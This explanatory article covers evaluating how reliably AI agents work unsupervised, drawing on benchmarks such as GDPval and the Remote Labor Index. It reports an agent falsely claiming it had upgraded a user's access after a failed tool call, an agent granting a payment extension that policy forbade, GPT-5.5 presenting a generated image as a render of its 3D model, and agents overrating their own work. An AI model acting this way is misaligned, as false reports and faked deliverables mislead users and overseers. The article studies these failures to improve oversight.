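# How far AI agents can be trusted to work without close human supervision, and how to test them before deployment

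## Agents, supervision, and doing a task once versus doing it dependably

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as files, a browser, a code interpreter or an email account, and chooses its own next step until it judges the task done. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, but an agent can open a customer's record, change it and write to the customer before any person has looked. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from conversational answers to persistent work, and notes that early agents were so fragile that a single failed tool call could derail a whole run. Anyone considering using an agent therefore has to decide whether that agent may do that particular job without someone checking each output.

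Researchers have not settled on a definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two from industry. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic describes systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions cover software that acts for stretches without a person watching. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent.

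### One office task, step by step

An agent's model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it the instruction, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the record and passes the record back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a closing message or the run reaches a limit.

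Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) published the trace of one such run in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built Thinkingbox, a test environment in which agents handle requests inside simulated businesses. In this run, a second language model plays an employee of an online bank who asks the internal IT desk to upgrade his access to an application called the Admin Panel.

The agent searches the bank's policies and finds that it should verify the employee's current access and, if that differs from the level he wants, treat this as a new access request. It asks him for his email address, his current access level and a reason. It then checks the personnel system, which lists him as an active customer support lead, and the access-management system, which shows that he has read-only access. So far the agent has made no mistake. It then calls the tool that grants access and requests the higher level,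 but the tool returns an error because the employee already has access to this application. The agent should then have revoked the read-only assignment, granted the new one, verified it and documented the change in a support ticket. Instead, it tells the employee that it has updated his access and ends the run. The databases are unchanged. The automatic checker finds 12 access records instead of the 13 that a correct run leaves, and five support tickets instead of six.

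A supervisor could have stepped in at several points. Someone approving the grant request could have seen the read-only assignment in the previous result and asked for its removal first. The error message was explicit, so even a crude rule to stop and call a person when a change to a record fails would have worked. The false closing message would have been much harder to catch, because it was fluent and specific, and a reviewer would have had to open the access system to find the error. If nobody checks, the employee learns the truth when he next tries to use his new rights, the IT desk has no ticket to follow up, and the request is counted as closed.

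That failure left everything as it was, but in another trace from the same benchmark, the agent made a change it should not have made. A car insurance customer with an overdue payment of $210 asked for an extension. The agent looked up her history, which showed two payment arrangements in the past 12 months, the most that her customer tier allows, and granted a third. No tool call failed, so a supervisor who watched only for error messages would have missed the mistake. To catch it in time, a person would have to check the action against the policy before the extension took effect.

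In both cases the agent had the evidence against its own action in front of it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same in 68 of 95 failed runs, all from systems in which several agents work together. Something in the record of those 68 runs contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. Across all 95 runs, the error typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through. A language model annotated the runs, and people have not yet checked whether they agree with its labels. The sample also includes only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed. The figures still suggest that a supervisor should look at the tool results the agent passed over.

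### Degrees of supervision

Close supervision means that a competent person checks each consequential step or output before it takes effect. Many arrangements are weaker than this. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) describes how companies usually loosen supervision in stages. At first the agent only proposes actions and a person decides. Next it acts on its own except at checkpoints for consequential actions, and then it works freely within limited permissions. The table divides supervision into somewhat finer degrees and applies each one to the failed access upgrade.

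| Degree | What the person does | The failed access upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every step | Reads each tool call, look-ups included, before it runs | The person can stop the run before the grant request, and again at the error |
| Shadow running | Handles the live request; the agent's version has no effect | The employee gets his access from the person, and a comparison exposes the agent's mistake |
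| Approving consequential steps | Approves only actions that change records, spend money or leave the organisation | The grant request comes up for approval; the later error may not |
| Reviewing finished work | Checks each output once the agent has finished | The reviewer finds the failure only by opening the access system |
| Spot checks | Examines, say, one request in twenty | There is a 5% chance that anyone looks |
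| Weekly summary | Reads totals and exceptions | The request appears as completed |

With each row down the table, more time passes before anyone can find an error, and the person relies more on the agent's own account of its work. Many organisations have stayed near the top. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Review takes up the time of people who could do the job themselves, and it can also fail. In another study they cite, 36 participants overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault.

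The right degree of autonomy for an agent may differ from job to job. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, give the example of an agent that can write a standard sorting routine unaided but can only assist with preparing a lecture on algorithms. They therefore measure an agent's autonomy by the most complex class of tasks it completes from start to finish at or above a chosen success rate.

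### Competence and reliability

Competence is the ability to do a kind of task to the standard a qualified person would have to meet. Reliability is doing so repeatedly, under ordinary variation, with failures that are foreseeable and limited in harm. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks airline passengers and gets 70% of cases right. It is competent in the sense that it can find the flight, apply the fare rules and issue the ticket, as one good run would show. But an airline could not let it handle the queue unsupervised. How it fails matters too. At the same 70% success rate, the airline has a slow but usable system if the agent hands the other cases to a clerk, but a serious problem if it gives those passengers confirmations for seats that don't exist.

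Three measures help to keep the two apart. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the acceptance standard, a rule fixed before the test for whether a client or employer would take the work as it stands. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt at a task succeeds with chance p, independently of the others, then

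pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The rebooking agent succeeds on 70% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is about 97%, and its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) is 34.3%.

Nobody knows p in practice, so evaluators estimate both measures from repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the standard method, which is to take every possible group of k runs and find the fraction with at least one success, or with only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of them, and 35 of those contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29%. Cubing the observed 70% instead gives 34%. This shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average, because an observed rate that is too high causes a larger error when cubed than one that is too low by the same amount.

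Pass@k is useful only where something can pick out the good attempt, as in programming, where a developer can generate several versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes. Without such a check, the successful attempt can't be told apart from the failures, so a high pass@k doesn't justify leaving an agent unsupervised. Pass^k is better suited to that decision, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* calls it the true measure of readiness for production. This slightly overstates the case, because the evaluator chooses k, and with a large enough k any agent or person who ever makes a mistake will score badly.

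Benchmark scores are averages over tasks of unequal difficulty, so they don't follow the simple formulas. In Li and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B had a success rate of 51.7%, a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%. If its chance of success had been 51.7% on every task, pass^20 would have been about two in a million. The model must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and only occasionally on others.

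### How errors accumulate over a long task

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a single run. If a task has n necessary steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. At 95% per step, the chance of finishing a 20-step task is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance falls below one half at step 69 and is about 37% after 100 steps. A 90% chance of finishing requires about 99.5% accuracy per step over 20 steps and about 99.9% over 100.

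The formula holds only if every step has the same chance of success, the steps are independent, and no error can be corrected. Real runs break all of these conditions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an exact version, which multiplies the chance that step 1 succeeds by the chance that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 did, and so on to the last step. This product is correct however the steps depend on one another. Replacing each factor with an average success rate per step makes the result an approximation, which can be too high or too low.

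Dependence between steps often makes long tasks more likely to succeed than the formula p^n predicts. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with every step succeeding, and half are hard, with 90% success per step. The average is 95%, so the formula predicts that 36% of twenty-step tasks will succeed. The true figure is 56%, because all the failures fall on the hard requests. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of dependent calls between programs, reports a similar gap. GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time on average, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of them. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not penalize early mistakes that nothing later depended on. The rest plausibly arises because a model that copes with the start of a chain tends to cope with the remainder. These results contradict Alenezi's claim that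 p^n is an upper bound in practice.

Repair can help even more. Wang, Wen and colleagues model this with invented but reasonable numbers. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs anything, about 5% of runs are free of error after 100 steps, as p^n predicts. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, the share rises to about 60%, even though the chance of picking up an error is still 3% per step.

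One error can also lead to others, so an agent may do worse on a whole task than tests of its separate steps would suggest. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then waited through 81 further turns for an answer, all because it wrongly assumed that Alex had received the question. In an experiment cited in the same paper, Sinha and colleagues placed wrong earlier outputs in a model's record and found that its later accuracy fell. In ordinary use, an early coding agent running GPT-4 eventually succeeded at 90.5% of edits, but at only 57.2% after a failed edit. This is weaker evidence, because harder tasks may account for some of the difference.

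The formula p^n, where p is the chance of getting a single step right and n is the number of steps, is a reasonable first guess at how often an agent will finish a job, but it is a poor forecast. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats it as a baseline, not a confirmed law. The survey concludes that long runs tend to end either well or very badly, and that there is no reliable way yet to predict which. Even high accuracy on single steps is therefore no substitute for counting whole jobs completed from start to finish when deciding how much supervision an agent needs, and the count should include how bad the failures were.

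## A generated presentation as proof of competence

A manager gives an agent a year of regional sales spreadsheets, a customer survey and three internal memos, and asks for a presentation explaining to the board why margins fell in one region. Twenty minutes later the agent returns fourteen slides with a clear storyline, tidy charts and a recommendation. An analyst would have needed two days, so the manager concludes that the agent can do an analyst's job.

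She has drawn four conclusions: that the deck is correct, that the agent would produce another as good, that it could do the rest of an analyst's work, and that it could do all this with nobody checking. Each depends on the one before, so her doubts compound, as errors do over a long task. If she is 80% sure of each, given the ones before it, she should be only about 41% sure of all four. What she saw is evidence mainly for the first conclusion, and weaker evidence than it looks.

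### Errors behind a tidy layout

In *PresentBench*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eight slide-making systems 238 assignments, each with real source material averaging 34 pages. A language model checked every deck against a list of yes-or-no items written for that assignment, and checked each slide for details that the sources contradicted or did not support. Google's NotebookLM, the best system overall, scored 81% on basics such as logical flow, 68% on including the required content, 56% on getting that content right, and 45% on the slide-by-slide check. On average, then, more than half the slides in a NotebookLM deck contained at least one detail that did not come from the sources.

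A deck's appearance was a poor guide to whether it had this problem. Gamma, another commercial product, scored 23% for visual design against NotebookLM's 63%, but it scored highest of the eight on the slide-by-slide check, at 54%. These products are from early 2026 and may have improved since.

In a second test, *SlideLab* (Vats, Sharma and Wang, 2026) used an AI examiner to check slides against the research papers they presented and count unsupported claims. Across 100 papers, it found an average of 1.48 per slide for Kimi Slides and 1.81 for Manus, both commercial products, and 0.71 for the researchers' own system. At those rates, a fourteen-slide deck would contain about 21, 25 and 10 unsupported claims respectively. An unsupported claim may still be true, since a slide can add true background that the paper lacks. The examiner can also be wrong, although the evaluation did detect false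 numbers that the researchers had planted.

An accurate deck can also fail by leaving out what its audience needs. The manager's board, for example, might get fourteen accurate slides that omit the contract responsible for the fall in margins. In *X+Slides*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) weighted facts from each source document by their usefulness to specialists, learners or decision makers. At its best, the research system DeepPresenter conveyed 71% of the information that mattered to its audience, by these weights. In a smaller test, NotebookLM reached 85%.

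The manager may not notice factual errors in the deck. In the PresentBench study, people ranked five decks at a time by overall quality, typically in about three minutes. The benchmark's scores matched their rankings better when the researchers left out the slide-by-slide check against the sources (the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.67) and worse when they left out visual design (it fell to 0.45). Chen and colleagues think that people in a hurry judge decks by structure and layout because they have no time to check facts. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the manager's situation well, since she may not have read the folder herself. People can do better when they know the material. The volunteers who compared decks for Vats and colleagues had the source paper in front of them, some had written it, and they complained repeatedly about factual errors in DeepPresenter's slides.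 *AppSci-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark that includes a slide-making task, scores layout separately from whether the sources support the content, and gives source support more than twice the weight of layout.

### The substituted render

Polished work can have worse flaws than a few wrong numbers. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) describes a freelance project in which a client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and wanted a dimensioned plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and render it, which means having software calculate how the room looks from a chosen viewpoint. The picture then shares the model's dimensions, so a builder can check whether the door will hit the basin by measuring the distance in the model.

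GPT-5.5 built a 3D model with malformed shapes and no surface textures. The attractive bathroom picture it delivered came from an image generator. The picture looked like a render but did not show the model, so nobody could rely on the model's measurements to build the room in the picture. The Center for AI Safety calls the render faked. Whether or not the agent meant to mislead, a client who judged the project by the picture would have paid for a design the agent had not produced.

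Automated checking did not solve the problem. The Center built an AI judge that opened the files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. It accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did. The Center says this is because a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect its geometry to catch such a substitution, and AI judges are weak at operating professional software for the same reasons AI workers are.

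Slides can hide the same fault. A chart made in presentation software usually includes a data table that anyone can open, but an image of a chart has none. Vats and colleagues counted fabricated or illegible figures and unsupported claims, and found about one such problem for every two slides in DeepPresenter's decks and one for every six in those from Kimi Slides.

### One success, and the best of five

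Even if the manager checks every number and finds the deck correct, she still needs to know how many attempts it took. If an agent produces a good deck 40% of the time and the presenter runs it five times, he has about a 92% chance of getting at least one good deck (the agent's pass@5). The audience sees only that deck, although the agent fails 60% of the time. The presenter may not intend to deceive anyone, because people naturally keep the version that worked. Researchers do this too. Vats and colleagues ran one of the systems in their comparison with three different templates per paper and kept its best score.

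Bayes' rule shows how selection should affect the manager's beliefs. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the agent succeeds 95% of the time, which might be good enough for her purposes, or 50% of the time, which would not. To update her odds that it is the 95% agent, she multiplies them by the probability of the result she saw under the 95% rate, divided by its probability under the 50% rate. After one success that nobody selected, that ratio is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, so her odds move from 1:1 to 1.9:1, a probability of about 66%.

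If she sees only the best of five attempts, the good agent would almost certainly show her a success, but the poor one would too 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so her probability that the agent is good rises only from 50% to 51%.

| What the manager sees | Chance with the 95% agent | Chance with the 50% agent | Her probability that it is the 95% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
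| One unselected run, a success | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| The best of five runs, a success | nearly 100% | 97% | 51% |
| All five runs, all successes | 77% | 3% | 96% |
| All five runs, three successes | 2% | 31% | 6% |

In each of the last three rows, the presenter runs the agent five times. The rows differ in whether he shows the failures. The example assumes only two kinds of agent and independent runs, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between the rows.

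### Tasks chosen by the presenter, and help nobody sees

A presenter can also select the task. Suppose the 50% agent always succeeds at summarising sales figures and always fails when two sources conflict, and that its work is split evenly between the two. A presenter who knows this will ask for a summary. The weak agent then succeeds every time, while the strong one succeeds perhaps 95% of the time, so a success leaves the manager's probability that she has the strong agent at about 49%, slightly below where she began. Repeating the demonstration would not help her, because the weak agent would succeed at every further summary too.

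Human help is harder to see than selection, since much of it happens before the run starts. Someone has removed the duplicate files from the folder, worked out which spreadsheet is current, and written an instruction that names the audience, the period and the points to cover. After the run, someone may correct a label or replace a chart. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time and a colleague quietly fixes three quarters of its failures, the combined success rate is 85%. That may be a good way to make slides, but the 85% measures the agent and the colleague together.

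Recorded demonstrations leave out even more. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) shows the model operating software, with a footnote saying that the clips are "edited excerpts" and that the times are taken from the full runs. Editing makes long runs watchable, but it also prevents viewers from counting the agent's mistakes or seeing how it recovered from them. The page also calls Astra OpenAI's best model for following templates and laying out slides clearly. This claim is about form, and a deck can meet both standards and still contain wrong numbers.

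### Blind comparison with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, is the best-known large test of finished office work, and it avoids several of these weaknesses. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done. Each task calls for a finished product such as a slide deck, spreadsheet or report, usually comes with reference files, and takes a professional about seven hours.

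For a subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from the AI and a professional, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers sampled each model three times per task and had three experts grade each sample, so a model's score did not rest on one unusually good presentation. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes named itself in its work and other models had recognisable styles.

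Scores have risen quickly. In the original paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from the first half of 2026, reports wins or ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GDPval is OpenAI's own benchmark, and the company's later tables for GPT-6 Astra include no GDPval score, but the rise is too large to dismiss. As of late 2026, agents can probably make a professional-looking deck from a well-prepared folder.

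But a deck that wins or ties against a professional's doesn't necessarily meet an acceptance standard. It may still contain an error that would embarrass the manager in front of her board, while a deck that loses may be usable. To find out how bad the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate the cases in which GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that the AI's work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 23% of the ratings put the AI's version ahead, which shows how much experts disagree. Roughly 29% described the work as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that called it catastrophic, meaning dangerously wrong or harmful, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud.

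GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost about 61% of comparisons, ignoring ties. This implies that around 18% of its products were unfit for use and nearly 2% were dangerous. If the same proportions held for the 15% of comparisons that GPT-5.5 lost, about 4% of its products would be unfit and about one in 220 dangerous. They may not hold, because the newer model may fail in different ways. But at that rate, a team that produces twenty decks a week could expect about one dangerous deck every eleven weeks, and could not tell which one from the average score.

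### What the experts said about formatting and accuracy

The experts also explained their choices. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, including document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude won or tied more often overall. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while the other three models analysed lost most often for not following instructions. All of them sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

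Formatting is part of the job, so good design did not necessarily mislead the experts. Black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDF files, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. A client could reasonably reject those files whatever the quality of the analysis. However, Brand and Burnham, who reviewed GDPval for the research organisation Epoch AI in February 2026, point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that little is known about how the graders were encouraged to judge as a paying customer would, rather than on superficial features.

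In one experiment, a general prompt was enough to improve GPT-5's presentation. Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert every document to images, look at them and fix what was wrong. It then inspected its own files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also asked for checks of correctness, so some of the gain may have come from better content. But most of its detailed instructions concern fonts, cut-off text and overlapping graphics, and following them would also improve the look of a deck with a wrong conclusion.

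The researchers also tried generating four versions and letting a second GPT-5 instance pick the best. This builds the selection effect from the best-of-five example into the system. The demonstration is fair if the buyer gets the same arrangement, but misleading if a person picks the best version and the deployed agent gets only one attempt.

### From one deck to the rest of an analyst's job

GDPval provides much less evidence about the manager's third conclusion. Its tasks are one-shot, so the agent receives a complete request and hands over a product. Brand and Burnham note that a task package contains only the information needed, with no old drafts, irrelevant files or company politics. They conclude that even very high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole professions, and that people would instead shift their effort from doing tasks to delegating and checking them. They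 also found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a date now past, so a model asked to forecast the energy market for the first half of 2025 may be able to look up what happened.

An analyst spends much of her time on work before and after she makes the slide deck. She finds out that the finance director who asked about margins really wants to know about one supplier. She notices that the northern office changed its accounting in March, calls to find out why, and persuades the manager that the board should see a different comparison. Afterwards she answers questions about the slides. Anyone given clean files and a precise request starts with much of that work already done.

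Patwardhan and colleagues tested a small part of this by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5's results got worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The test used an earlier version of the task set and a model that is now more than a year old, so the size of the drop matters less than its cause. OpenAI says Astra is better at filling routine gaps and at asking questions when the answer would change the outcome. A manager can test that by giving Astra a vague request of the sort she gives her staff.

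### Nobody checking

The fourth conclusion is tempting because review takes so much time. In the GDPval tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and an expert took 109 minutes to assess the AI's version. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professional if nobody checked its work. If an expert reviewed every product, and a professional redid from scratch each one that failed to beat the human version, the whole process was only 1.12 times faster. The same formula with GPT-5.5's rate of wins or ties and an unchanged running time gives about 2.3 times. Most of the speedup therefore depends on leaving out the review. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that their calculation omits the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which review is meant to prevent. They also think it understates the speedup in one respect, since people get quicker at checking with practice.

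If the sender does not check a generated deck, the recipient often has to. In a September 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of the 1,150 full-time US desk workers they surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Respondents estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with.

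The survey has obvious weaknesses. Recipients had to guess which work came from AI and estimate their own lost time, and the survey did not measure how much time they lose to poor human work. BetterUp, one of the organisations behind it, sells workplace coaching. The survey is better evidence that the problem is common than of how much time it wastes. It does identify work that a demonstration leaves out, since a colleague who receives the deck has to figure out what its recommendation is based on.

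A polished report can also get past people whose job is to check it. In July 2025 the Australian government's employment department published a review of a computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The consultancy Deloitte wrote it under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte had agreed to repay the final instalment, and that a corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI system. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

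Deloitte's staff used a language model in preparing the report, and people remained responsible for what they delivered, so the case cannot show how often autonomous agents invent references. But the false references got through both a professional firm and a government department before a reader who knew the literature caught them. An agent that works unsupervised has no such reader, and agents often rate their own work too highly.

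### What a demonstration can establish

One real success, even the best of five attempts, still shows that an agent can do the task. It also suggests that success is not extremely rare, since an agent with a true success rate of one in a thousand would produce a good deck in five attempts only about 0.5% of the time. A manager who had assumed that no software could turn her folder into a coherent argument should change her mind if she has checked the deck and knows what help the agent had.

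A demonstration can also show her what to test. She might notice that the agent read only the first sheet of each workbook, never opened the survey, or treated a guess in a memo as fact. Each observation suggests a case for a proper trial. A failure during a demonstration is especially informative because presenters try to avoid failures. In the example with two kinds of agent, a single unselected failure lowers the probability of the 95% agent from 50% to about 9%.

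### Questions to ask at a demonstration

- How many times did you run this task before today, and can we see every result? If the presenter kept no record, treat the deck as the best of an unknown number.
- Can the agent do one of our tasks now? Bring the folder from a finished project whose answer you know, ideally one in which two files disagree.
- What did people do before, during and after the run? Ask for the full instruction, the original folder and the log of the agent's actions.
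- Where did this number come from? Pick five figures, including one that the recommendation depends on, and trace each to a cell or a page.
- Can we open the working files? Check that charts have data behind them, that spreadsheets contain formulas and that a render matches its 3D model.
- What happens if we remove a file that the agent needs? It should report the gap. If it returns an equally confident deck, find out what it put in place of the missing data.
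- What happens if we cut the instruction in half? See whether it asks a sensible question or makes an assumption, and whether it tells you about the assumption.
- Is this the system we would be buying? The model version, tools, time limit and number of attempts should all match.
- What is the worst deck it has produced, who noticed, and how long did that take?

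## Paid freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of freelance projects such as product animations, floor plans, adverts and data dashboards, most of which clients had already paid a professional to do. It measures how often an AI agent, given the client's brief and files, returns work that the client would accept. The data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that warns about AI risks, released it in October 2025. The best agent at the time passed 2.5% of the projects, and by November 2026 the best agent passed about 40%.

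### From an old job to a test project

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They kept fewer than half of the 550 samples, because each project had to be complete, anonymous and viewable in a web browser. They also added a few dozen projects from other sources, including 33 whose creators they found online. The final benchmark has 240 projects.

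Each project consists of a brief, input files and the deliverable that the professional produced. The professionals reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5 hours. A few very long projects, up to 450 hours, raise the mean. The median price was $200 and the mean was $633.

Three evaluators separately compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's. Each decides whether the agent's version satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Evaluators forgive any minor flaw that the professional's version also has. A project passes if a majority of evaluators accept the agent's version, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but switched to one overall judgement because a design could satisfy every item and still fall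 short of professional standards.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they would have agreed about that often by chance, because nearly everything failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence of the evaluators' accuracy. They reviewed every deliverable the evaluators had accepted, and re-examined 50 random comparisons without finding any work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. But those checks date from 2025, when most flaws were glaring and an evaluation took 11 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to need more time, and to disagree more, as the work improved. The evaluators also know which deliverable is the AI's, whereas GDPval's graders compared unlabelled work.

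### An apartment in more than 25 files

One of the projects is the apartment redesign in which GPT-5.5 delivered a generated picture in place of a render. Brand and Burnham report that the freelancer took 22 hours. The brief asks for:

- a clean drawing of the client's scanned floor plan, to scale, in two file formats;
- six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches, and one CAD (computer-aided design) file containing all six;
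- three designs for the bathroom, each with at least three renders, a sheet of materials and pictures of the wall finishes, together with the 3D model;
- four technical plans for the chosen layout, covering lighting, toilet installation, electrical outlets and floor finishes.

That makes more than 25 files, and they all have to describe the same rooms. The bathroom wall behind the toilet, for instance, appears in the traced plan, the layouts, the 3D model, the renders and the installation plan. If the agent misreads the wall's length when tracing the scan, the mistake can spread to all of them, and converting the plan's metric units to feet and inches can introduce another. Evaluators have instructions to stop and fail a project as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable, however good the other files are.

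The Center for AI Safety compared three newer models on this project in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 did best, with a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed 3D model than the others, but its work still would not have passed as finished. It also fell short on a jewellery project, where the client wanted an existing engagement ring redesigned around a marquise-cut stone, with a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but up close, the prongs that hold the stone had a crude rounded shape.

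Agents did well much earlier on projects with fewer interdependent parts. In 2025, the agent Manus passed a project that required two Halloween adverts for Facebook, combining recipe photos with three short pieces of text.

### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
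| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 2–7% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | 4–10% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | 5–13% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16–26% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 17–27% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

The October scores come from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group. The latest comes from Welingelichte Kringen's news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), which reproduces the top of the 10 November ranking. Some accounts give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects is 35 passes, so Fable 5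 apparently passed three of the remaining 22.

The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals, but we can calculate them from the scores and the number of projects. For Fable 5.2, the standard error is √(0.413 × 0.587 / 240), or about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 48%. (The table uses a variant of this formula that works better for very low scores.) Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by a single project, which is too small a difference to show which is better. The early rise from 2.5% to 4.17% was only four projects and could also be luck. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects over Opus 5.5 is too large to be luck.

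These ranges account only for uncertainty from the choice of projects in the index. They leave out evaluators' mistakes and variation in an agent's results from one attempt to the next. A score of 41.3% could mean that Fable 5.2 would always succeed on about two fifths of the projects, or that it has a moderate chance on most of them. One deliverable per project isn't enough to tell which is true, and a client who wants to send the agent the same kind of job every week needs to know.

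There is also a small risk that models have seen some of the projects in training. The researchers published ten of them and say they score agents on the other 230. However, the published percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so the scores seem to include the ten public projects. These could raise an agent's score by at most about four percentage points.

Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Center describes the score as doubling every three months and suggests that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling rate fits the results so far, since the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, about four doublings, in a little over a year. But the score can double only once more, to about 83%, and the remaining projects may also be harder.

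### Better models and better equipment

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the agents' tools also improved. In the first round, agents had about an hour and up to $30 per project, but they spent $2.34 on average. Brand and Burnham point out that the desktop some agents used could not run Photoshop and certain other standard programs. Other agents worked from a command line and called a separate model to generate video, so their videos had that model's flaws, such as garbled text. GPT-5 passed four projects from the command line and two when it controlled a desktop with mouse and keyboard, though these numbers are too small to prove much.

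By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which cost more per token. The models ran in Claude Code and Codex CLI, scaffolds that programmers use every day, with an added tool for operating the desktop.

The Center also added a worker-critic loop. One agent, the worker, produces the deliverable. A second, the critic, opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief as a demanding client would. The worker then revises, and the cycle repeats until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out. The Center added the loop because workers overrated their own output and rarely examined it critically. Without a critic, an agent tends to stop early, so a larger budget goes unused.

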